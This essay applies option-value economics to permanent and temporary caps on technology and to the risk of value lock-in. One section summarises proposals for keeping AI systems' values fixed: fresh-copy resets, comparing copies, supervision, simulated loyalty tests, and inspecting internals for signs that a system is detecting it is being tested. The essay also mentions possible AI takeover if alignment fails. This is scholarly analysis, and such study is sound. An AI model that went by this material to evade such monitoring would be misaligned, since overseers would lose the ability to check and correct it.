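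Some evidence also suggests that people reason this way without being taught to. A laboratory experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before a later choice will commit themselves less today.

### The same reasoning applied to expansion

An example with invented numbers shows what changes if the choice to expand stays open. Suppose expansion has a chance p = 0.4 of turning out well, with a gain G = 100, and a chance of 0.6 of turning out badly, with a loss B = 80. A permanent cap is worth 0.

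If people have to decide now, once and for all, expansion is worth

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8,

so they should choose the permanent cap. But suppose they can hold off, find out which way expansion would go, and then act on what they learn. With probability 0.4 they discover that it would go well, and they expand and gain 100. With probability 0.6 they discover that it would go badly, and they stay where they are. Leaving the choice open is then worth

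0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.

Expansion in this example is still more likely to go badly than well, and anyone forced to choose today should still refuse it. A permanent cap is worse than keeping the choice open because it rules out the good future as well as the bad one.

The example also counts against haste. If p rises to 0.5, expansion is worth 50 − 40 = 10 on today's evidence, and people who had to decide now should go ahead. But waiting to learn is worth 50, so expanding irreversibly now would forgo 40. In general, the gain from learning before choosing is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)B. It is largest when the two are equal, which here happens at p ≈ 0.44, and it shrinks as people become more confident in either direction. At p = 0.95, learning is worth only 4, and a modest loss from waiting would outweigh it.

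Lawyers have used the same logic to defend restraint. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle under which society pays a premium to freeze the status quo while it gathers information, and he argues that American environmental statutes implicitly reflect option value. A temporary cap on technology could be such a freeze. Quasi-option value therefore counts against any irreversible choice, including a permanent cap, but it does not favor expansion over caps in general.

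The figure of 40 assumes that people learn the whole truth. Suppose instead that their evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, in good and bad futures alike. If they expand only when the evidence is favourable, they gain 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 from the good futures they identify correctly and lose 0.6 × 0.2 × 80 = 9.6 from the bad futures they mistake for good ones. The open choice is then worth 22.4. If the evidence is right less than about 55 per cent of the time, the open choice is worth nothing, because expansion would be a bad bet even after a favourable result. The case for keeping the choice open therefore depends on whether anyone can name something they might learn that would change their mind.

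The example also leaves out the value lost by waiting, the cost of enforcing a cap in the meantime and the risk that nobody lifts it. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that delaying an action often reduces its value and can make it impossible. How much this matters depends on what is being delayed. Costello and Kolstad study a mine whose owner loses nothing by leaving the ore in the ground, because its price is expected to rise enough to make up for the delay. If waiting can resolve any uncertainty about the environmental damage, an owner who is otherwise indifferent about when to dig should wait. The resources of space are like that ore to someone who shares Bostrom's view that even a delay of millions of years is brief, but not to someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

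Real choices also come in degrees, whereas land in the simplest model is either wild or fully developed. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of that model's conclusions need changing when many levels of development are possible. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail to do so when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

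### When people can learn only by going ahead

In the wild land case, the owner can learn about rare plants by studying them without clearing the forest. In other cases, only development provides the information. An oil company may not know whether the rock off the coast of California holds enough oil to be worth extracting until it drills. In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann call these independent and dependent learning. When learning is dependent, leaving the site alone provides no new information, which strengthens the case for some development.

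When development itself provides information, the amount worth doing depends on how much a small amount reveals. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. On that assumption, the company should drill one exploratory well and then decide about the rest of the field. If a small amount of development reveals little, the best amount may be larger. Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning usually described environmental decisions better, because the main uncertainty is about the value of what development would destroy.

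Both descriptions partly fit expansion. People can study the effects of a new technology on paper, in models and from earlier technologies, but some effects appear only after somebody builds it. In the example, suppose that a trial at 5 per cent of full scale shows whether expansion would go well, and that any harm from the trial is proportional to its size. If expansion would go badly, the harm is 0.05 × 80 = 4, and people then stop. The plan is worth 40 − 0.6 × 4 = 37.6, much more than a cap that forbids the trial. With a trial at half of full scale, the plan would still be worth 16.

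A colony of a few hundred people on Mars might be a trial of this kind. A self-replicating machine of the sort that worried Joy could not be one, because a single machine that escapes control may do as much damage as a thousand. The experiment can't be run on a small scale, and people would learn the result too late to use it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the release of genetically modified organisms as a case where new information comes only from an irreversible commitment. He shows that the usual reason to hold back can then disappear, because waiting brings no information to set against the benefits of going ahead. This doesn't make the commitment safe, but it does mean that the decision rests on today's odds, which in the example favour the cap by 8.

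### The option value used by investors

"Option value" has another meaning in economics, and confusing the two leads to mistakes about when to wait. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Their basic case is a firm deciding whether to build a factory it cannot resell.

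Suppose the factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth about $773 today, even though the firm loses the first year's sale. The option to wait is worth the difference, about $173.

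Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same quantity as quasi-option value, since both involve gaining by learning before choosing. Later work showed that they differ. As Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?*, quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of being able to wait, given that one will learn. The latter is the best that people can do when they may act now or later, minus the best they could do if they had to act now or never.

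The difference becomes visible in the expansion example if expanding at once brings an extra benefit that people lose by waiting.

| Extra benefit of expanding at once | Value of expanding now | Value of waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Wait |
| 20 | 12 | 40 | 40 | 28 | Wait |
| 50 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Expand now |

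Quasi-option value is 40 in every row because the extra benefit doesn't affect how much people would learn by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's measure falls to zero once acting now is better, so a positive figure is enough to show that people should wait. A positive quasi-option value shows only that they would learn something useful by waiting, and they still have to compare it with what they would lose by waiting. Arguments for delaying a technology often establish that more research would be valuable, which isn't enough to show that delay is the better choice.

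### Uncertainty about what is valuable

People may be unsure how to judge the result of expansion, as well as what that result would be. Two people could agree on every fact about a galaxy full of settlers and still disagree about whether it was better than a quiet Earth, and a single person could be torn between the two views.

Bostrom thinks we should treat such moral uncertainty much as we treat uncertainty about facts. Suppose an action would reduce biodiversity and do nothing else that matters, and we don't know whether biodiversity is valuable in itself. The action might be bad and could not be good, so we have a reason not to take it. Most choices about technology are harder, because expansion is a great good on some moral views and a disaster on others. But if people can put both views on one scale, the calculation in the earlier example still works, with p as their confidence in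 the view that expansion is good.

In the section "Keeping our options alive" of his 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that we may not yet be able to imagine the best ends humanity could pursue. He therefore sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. He illustrates the danger of settling too early with a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a terribly flawed future that merely looked best at the time.

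Bostrom lists four things humanity needs in order to choose well. Only some of these are forms of capability, so a cap would not affect all four in the same way.

| What humanity needs | What it is for, according to Bostrom | Could it improve under a cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgment | Predicting what each option would lead to and understanding its value | Partly, though some instruments and ways of improving the mind may lie above the ceiling |
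| A greater ability to solve global problems of coordination | Widening the set of options | Largely, since treaties and institutions need little new technology |
| Greater technological capability and more resources | Widening the set of options | Only up to the ceiling |
| Values that nothing has corrupted along the way | Making humanity want to use its options well | Yes, but it could also get worse |

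A permanent cap closes off the third for good and limits the first. A temporary cap might help if it let judgment and coordination catch up with technology. Bostrom allows for this, since he thinks some capabilities might doom any civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination.

Bostrom's example is a discovery that gives great destructive power to large numbers of individuals, with no defence against it. In a big enough population, somebody would use it. Nuclear weapons could have been like this, but they need a rare ingredient that is expensive to make. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colours, and a discovery of this kind is a black ball. Each draw adds to what people can do, but a black ball destroys the civilization that draws it, along with all its remaining options. Gaining a capability can therefore reduce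 the choices people have later.

How strongly this supports keeping expansion possible depends on how people learn about values. If they learn by argument and reflection, moral learning is independent in Fisher and Hanemann's sense, meaning that it does not require capability to grow. A civilisation could stop where it is, think for a thousand years and then decide. Parfit's hope that ethics would progress without new technology fits this view. But if answering the hardest moral questions takes minds much better than ours, as Bostrom's call for "far greater intelligence" suggests, the inquiry itself requires some growth in capability. A cap meant to last until philosophers had answered those questions might then never end, because they could not answer them under the cap.

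### Who will make the later choice?

The landowner in Arrow and Fisher's case trusts the person who will decide later because she will decide herself, but a civilisation cannot be sure that its future decision-makers will deserve that trust. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a popular argument for this reason. The argument is that people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good should still work to prevent extinction, because our descendants can learn more and can always end civilisation later if that would be best.

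The post replies that in the worst futures nobody would be able to take up this option. The inhabitants of a dystopia would probably lack the power or the will to stop it, since a world whose people could reflect carefully and act together for the common good would probably not have become one. The post quotes the researchers Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who make the same point about settling space. They expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who they think would make worse decisions than we would now. Lukas Gloor, also quoted there, adds that the greatest danger comes from accidentally passing a point of no return. He argues that where thoughtful altruists hold power, most bad futures will already have been averted.

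The objection is that the formula's first term, E[max(W₀, W₁)], is wrong because it assumes that whoever chooses later will pick the outcome we would judge better. If they use other standards, or if nobody is able to choose, learning does not guarantee a gain. In the extreme case where expansion goes ahead in every bad future regardless of the evidence, the open choice in the example is worth −8 again, and the permanent cap is better.

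People who are free, well informed and in no hurry can also misuse an open option. One commenter on the post called this option disvalue, since keeping options open also keeps open the option of losing control and ending up in the worst case. Another doubted that careful reflection would help much, because people might reflect at length and still endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders and dissenters, or accept a serious risk of enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. He thought that option value works best for a single person's own choices, and even then the person may become selfish or lose their ideals. Bostrom himself writes that humanity would ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case it decided after long deliberation that this was best. But he adds that this might be beneficial only if humanity had first become wise enough not to use those means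 by mistake.

These objections show that the worth of a choice depends on who will make it. They do less to support a permanent cap, because a cap depends on future people too. Every generation has to enforce it, and indifferent or malicious people who come to power can drop it and expand anyway. The cap protects against them only if they cannot undo it, and then better people cannot undo it either. Anyone who favours a permanent cap on these grounds needs a reason to think it would restrain bad rulers more than good ones. Many caps would probably do the opposite, since scrupulous governments are more likely to keep an inconvenient promise.

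Gloor gives option value some weight. He says that some risks of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and that our descendants might find considerations that change how we should think about reducing those risks. He also suggests that if many people eventually come to favour a large and flourishing future, this may be a sign that the future will go better than it now appears. He thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but not overwhelmingly so for someone who gives only a small chance to the views on which a large future is good.

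Bostrom's version is also easier to defend than the popular one, because he does not claim that any surviving humanity will choose well. He wants a future humanity with great powers "and a propensity to use them wisely", so his list includes uncorrupted values. The post's conclusion is compatible with this. It recommends working to improve the future that humanity will have if it survives, and explicitly does not recommend making extinction more likely. On both accounts, people who want to keep expansion possible also have to care about who will decide on it. A faster route to capability could make the choice worth less if it damages those people's judgment or values.

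One reader of the post wanted a narrower title, because the argument is about extinction and people might take it as a case against keeping options open in general. Another suggested that preventing undesirable lock-in is good whatever one expects of the future, since it leaves room to correct mistakes. The author agreed with most of this but noted that a lock-in that is not itself good might still prevent something worse.

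## How could values or rulers become fixed for good, and would enforcing a cap make that likelier?

The option to expand is worth little if one ruler, or one set of values, controls it forever. No ruler has kept power forever so far, and the reasons past regimes fell show what would have to change for one to last permanently.

### Why no regime has lasted

Rulers die, and their successors often want something different. *AGI and Lock-in* draws on the work of the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was the main cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Democracies change in a similar way as new voters replace old ones. But it is unclear how much ageing matters. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because he would soon lose power for some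 other reason.

Outsiders can end a regime too. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the war. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without fighting it. Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state needs loyal successors to last, but while it has free rivals it must either expose those future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. He concludes that the great dangers are technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

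New technology also upsets plans. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Regimes also depend on people who can refuse to obey. Soldiers and police who turn against a government can overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

### How advanced AI could remove each cause

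Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove all of these sources of change. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and ask what someone determined to build a lasting institution could do with it. They argue that such an institution would be feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

The institution first needs a record of its purpose. Written texts leave too much out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology creates. An AI system could study the founders' aims, discuss hard cases with them at length and later answer questions on their behalf. If people learned to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, the institution could consult copies of the founders.

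It then has to keep the record intact. Digital storage makes this easy, because a computer can compare several copies and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million. Storing copies all over the world protects the record from local disasters such as fires, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

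Perfect storage does not prevent *drift*, a gradual change in what the institution's AI systems pursue. These systems have to learn about the world to act competently, and learning might change their values, as it does with people. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several checks. When a difficult question comes up, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It can also give other copies the arguments in a different order and see whether they all agree. Systems that do long, complicated work can have supervisors that know less about the work but have changed less since the start. Testers can put a system through simulated crises to see whether it stays loyal, and can inspect its internal computations for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is being tested.

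Some arguments might still change the copies' minds. An institution that feared this enough could shield its systems from those arguments, stop all work in philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions arose. Rulers could therefore impose a permanent cap to lock in their values.

The last step is enforcement. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, and used AI systems for all its essential work, would not depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides. It could also run enough of these systems to watch every person on Earth. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could together perform roughly as many operations as a human brain, or more. At that price, one full-time watcher would have cost about $88,000 a year, far too much to pay for everybody, but the price of computation has historically fallen by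 a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. The institution might not need to watch people so closely, because it would mainly have to stop them from building weapons or armies that could threaten it, and from leaving for parts of space that it did not control.

All of this depends on *alignment*, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Nobody has fully solved that problem, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that lock-in requires only an easier version of it. The systems don't need to be much cleverer than people. They can be slow and take a lot of work to check, because a dominant institution can forbid faster rivals. They need to share the founders' values only roughly, as long as the founders trust them more than a long line of human heirs. If alignment fails altogether, the three expect AI systems with other goals to end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics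 would not continue then either.

They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology if it had to. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes further ways values could persist. He imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect, since whoever held power when it arrived could stay in office.

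Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and people might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of him would not need to watch them. Moral change could also stop without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances the same way, a generation that could give its descendants its own moral beliefs might end that progress.

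People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could remove his own ability to doubt, and others could make their political loyalties permanent to prove their commitment or because their neighbours expected it. Such a change would be hard to reverse if it also made them want to keep it.

These technologies would be more dangerous in a world with a *hegemon*, meaning a country, company or alliance that dominates all the others. MacAskill thinks one is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AI matches human abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, show how a small lead could produce a hegemon if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one country is a single unit of time ahead of its rival. The ratio of their economies is then

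e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1),

which is about 20 at t = 1 and 150 at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

A new hegemon could secure permanent power in stages. Leaders who were confident of surviving for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

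MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, and that most of this reduction will come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, its variance would be 2,500. Events that shifted the odds to 79 to 21, in either direction, would lower the variance to about 1,660, or by about a third. His figure is a personal judgment, not the output of a model. It relies partly on human-level AI arriving this century, which forecasts he cites from the website Metaculus put at 77 per cent likely by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100.

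### Would the effects wash out?

A common objection is that the effects of anything short of extinction will eventually "wash out" as later upheavals erase them. History seems to support this. MacAskill replies that past turmoil does not guarantee future turmoil, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Much of the past turmoil came from death, disobedience and new inventions, which the technologies above could remove.

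The longer a civilisation lasts, the more time it also has to get stuck. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state that it will never leave, the chance that it has entered one passes 50 per cent after 693 years. This calculation assumes that such states exist, which sceptics may doubt.

MacAskill also thinks that the objection exaggerates the difference between extinction and other events. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. Someone who could not tell which civilisation would be better should therefore value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less than if nobody could replace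 us.

The economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) criticises an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, from the book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson points out that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor world domination. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly, and old software stops working properly even though it never dies. Immortal beings could also go on competing with one another. MacAskill's argument therefore requires a single power that somehow keeps its values fixed and then takes over the world. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that might produce one is a sudden leap by a single AI system, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power ruling the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

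*AGI and Lock-in* has a reasonable answer to the point about stable values. It relies on resets, comparisons between copies and close supervision, which a firm cannot apply to its staff, rather than assuming that AI systems will keep their values simply because they are immortal. But it acknowledges that not every possible source of drift can be identified and excluded. The point about takeover is harder to answer. Accelerating growth could produce a hegemon without a sudden leap, but only if its rivals failed to copy its technology, steal it or attack before the gap became too wide. The billion-year limit set by aliens offers little comfort, because the Earth has only about that long left.

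Hanson's objection to MacAskill's "long reflection" also applies directly to caps. MacAskill's book recommends a safe and stable period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. It also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such a pause could itself lock in values. He expects competition to make values converge in the long run, but thinks they would converge much faster under a central regulator.

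### What a worldwide cap requires

A worldwide cap needs someone who can detect and stop violations everywhere, even by governments. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines what this might involve. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

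That condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

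He sorts the dangers into types that would call for different responses.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Response he considers |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Surveillance that stops attackers while they prepare, in every country |
| A few powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first | Global governance strong enough to restrain states |
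| Many people each gain from an action that does a little damage | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than ours | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| A technology carries a danger that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though this may not be enough |

Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether is hardly realistic, and that it would mean permanent stagnation if it succeeded. He supports narrower limits, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers. He considers surveillance and global governance partly because, together, they could make it safe to let most technology continue. In his analysis, strong enforcement is therefore an alternative to a general cap. However, a narrow cap on something that anybody could build at home would need much the same enforcement.

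Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far surveillance might go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings as they arrive. It passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the world's population for less than 1 per cent of global output. A full-time AI watcher cost $88,000 a year in 2022 and would take between 11 and 36 years to become that cheap if computing prices kept falling at their historical rates. The system would have to be ready before the danger appeared, because it would take years to build and a discovery could spread within days.

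Bostrom deliberately says little about the drawbacks, but he lists some serious ones. Surveillance could help despots defeat rebellions or help an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a system built to stay on standby would be a risk because later rulers could turn it on, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that a system might be safer if several independent bodies had to consent before it could operate, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. He does not conclude that the protection would be worth the risk.

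### The case for keeping power divided

Caplan argues that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could bring about something worse. In a later Econlib post (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance, which he admitted involved guesswork, that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements whose members believed that the world faced a grave danger and that only great sacrifices could avert it. Climate change or engineered pandemics might now persuade states to unite in the same belief. 80,000 Hours considers perpetual totalitarianism much less likely than a long-lasting totalitarian regime, but thinks even the latter would cause immense suffering.

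*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay responding to Bostrom, argues that a state with the power to prevent a catastrophe would not necessarily do so. A government that watched everyone could stay rich without preventing pandemics, and might even start them to keep its position. Democracies also make poor choices when a small, organised group benefits, as with farm subsidies that economists have long considered wasteful. The essay considers it safer to let many people make their own decisions about technology, so that one person's mistake does not bind everyone, and to develop cheap defences such as vaccines and protective equipment. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world easier to destroy, and warns against relying too much on governance.

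The appeal to defences does not fully answer Bostrom's argument. He is worried about technologies that would devastate civilisation by default, so a weapon that ordinary vaccines could stop would not count. Inventing a defence is also not enough, because people may have to use it everywhere and all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. But critics can fairly reply that nobody knows whether a technology that dangerous exists, whereas governments have often abused their power.

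An enforcer could promise to act only against violations and to give up its powers once the danger had passed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a similar promise, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest warn that penalties that would restrain a country today may seem trivial once it dominates the world, and that a government that is sincere now may later change its aims or personnel. The promise becomes easier to believe if rivals doubt that such dominance is possible or expect it to be temporary. A permanent worldwide cap would offer little reassurance of either kind, because it would work only if the enforcer's dominance were real and lasting.

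### A safer future that is worth less

An enforcer could prevent catastrophe and still make the future worse. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a world where advanced biological weapons would let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. In their example, a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

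Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government. Its expected value is then 0.99 × 100 = 99 without that government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if nothing changes, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities under the world government. MacAskill and Assadi divide the overall change into two parts:

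(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part is the benefit of lower risk, 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second is the change in the quality of the future, 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, but someone following Bostrom's maxipok rule would count only the first part and so choose the world government.

The answer depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. With the same 5 per cent loss, the world government would be worth having if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. If it removed only the original 1 per cent risk, it would still be worth having if its harm faded soon enough. The gain and loss would be equal if the harm affected a fifth of the future's value, since a fifth of 5 is 1. Someone who expects the harm to fade within a few thousand years of a very long future should therefore accept the world government.

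Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal. MacAskill and Assadi doubt Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. An immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or avoid any argument that could change his mind. Groups might also divide the resources of space and use them well or badly, which would produce many futures of middling value.

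A permanent cap could lower K₁ in two ways. Humanity would lose whatever value depended on technology the cap forbids, and the people who enforced the cap could make life worse for those living under it.

### Could a low cap outlast its enforcers?

Many of the methods that could make a cap last for a very long time need technology that a low cap would forbid. If the cap ruled out human-level AI, its enforcement would depend on human officials, who grow old and are replaced by people with different views. Suppose a new generation of officials takes over every 30 years, and each generation has a 2 per cent chance of abandoning the cap. The cap then has about an even chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about one chance in 800 of lasting ten thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of abandonment would have to be about 1 in 48,000 per generation.

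These figures are invented, but they suggest that a low cap may be less durable than its critics fear. In the earlier comparison with a setback, that would raise r, the chance that somebody lifts the cap if lifting it would be good. But r is not quite the same as the chance that the cap ends, because officials could also abandon it at a dangerous moment or after a war.

Some of what a lasting cap needs may already exist. Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state that made full use of current technology could prevent many kinds of attack by individuals. A world government would also have no foreign rivals, which have helped bring down many past regimes. If Sandberg is right that ageing does little to shorten dictatorships, having no rivals might matter more to the government's survival than its officials' mortality. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI well short of human level in some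 areas, or some combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability.

A cap would probably last longest if its enforcer were exempt. A world authority could ban human-level AI for everyone else and use it to enforce the ban. It might also hold all technology at that level for good, because more capable AI in other hands could threaten it. But a government that obeyed a low cap itself would have trouble reaching lock-in escape velocity, since it could not keep improving its means of control. The danger of lock-in therefore depends on both the level of the cap and whether anybody can inspect the enforcer.

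### Locking in the ability to change

The same methods could also protect good institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, AI systems could defend elections against a coup without deciding who should win them. In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson's warning about central powers applies here too, because whoever protects the elections must be strong enough to defeat anyone who attacks them.

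Similar protection could make a temporary cap more likely to end. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties that AI systems could enforce indefinitely, even if every government came to regret signing. That would be alarming if the treaty set a permanent cap, but MacAskill and Assadi propose that major international treaties include clauses requiring governments to reauthorise them. A treaty could instruct its AI enforcers to stop enforcing a cap on a fixed date unless the parties voted to renew it. Officials who wanted to keep their powers could not then extend the cap by doing nothing, although everyone would have to trust the AI systems to stop.

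## Can going ahead close options too?

The earlier example valued an open choice at 40 by assuming that people who permit expansion can stop if they learn that it would go badly. Often they can't, because nobody can un-invent a weapon or recall a machine that copies itself. A parliament can quickly repeal a ban. Defenders of caps can therefore also use the economics of irreversible choice, arguing that if permission can't be reversed, a cap keeps the choice open.

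### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Economists have studied this problem most closely in the case of pollution. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility that standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The first comes from the policy itself. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait for better information. The second comes from the pollution. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, so cutting emissions early prevents damage that nobody could repair later. Pindyck calls this a "sunk benefit", and it is a reason to act sooner.

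Like the pollution policy, a cap on technology has both a sunk cost and a sunk benefit. The sunk cost is the good that expansion would have brought and that a later generation cannot recover, and the sunk benefit is the lasting harm that the cap prevents.

Pindyck's numerical example shows how the two compare. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. It can pay $2 billion to end the emissions now, or wait ten years and then decide. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, but in ten years that figure will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays at 2 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 4 per cent.

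Standard analysis values the prevented harm at $2.5 billion, so the country should pay the $2 billion at once. But paying is worthwhile only if the harm is above $16 a ton, so a country that waits will save its money if the figure falls to $10. With K for the cost of the policy, r here for the interest rate and T for the length of the wait, the expected saving is

K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = 2 × (1 − ½e^(−0.4)) ≈ $1.330 billion.

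Against this, the country suffers $0.824 billion of harm from the extra ten years of emissions. It also expects $0.419 billion of harm from later emissions, because it will keep polluting if the figure falls to $10. The total is $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion, though small changes to the example reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Advantage of waiting | Better choice |
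|---|---|---|
| None | $0.087 billion | Wait |
| The pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year | −$0.162 billion | Act now |
| The future harm is $0 or $40 a ton | $0.506 billion | Wait |
| Both of these changes | $0.341 billion | Wait |
| The country can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by cancelling it | −$0.098 billion | Act now |

The last row matters most for caps. When the country can get most of its money back, acting early becomes the flexible choice. A cap that people can lift has a similar advantage, because most of the capabilities above it will still be available afterwards. If people do lift it, they lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime.

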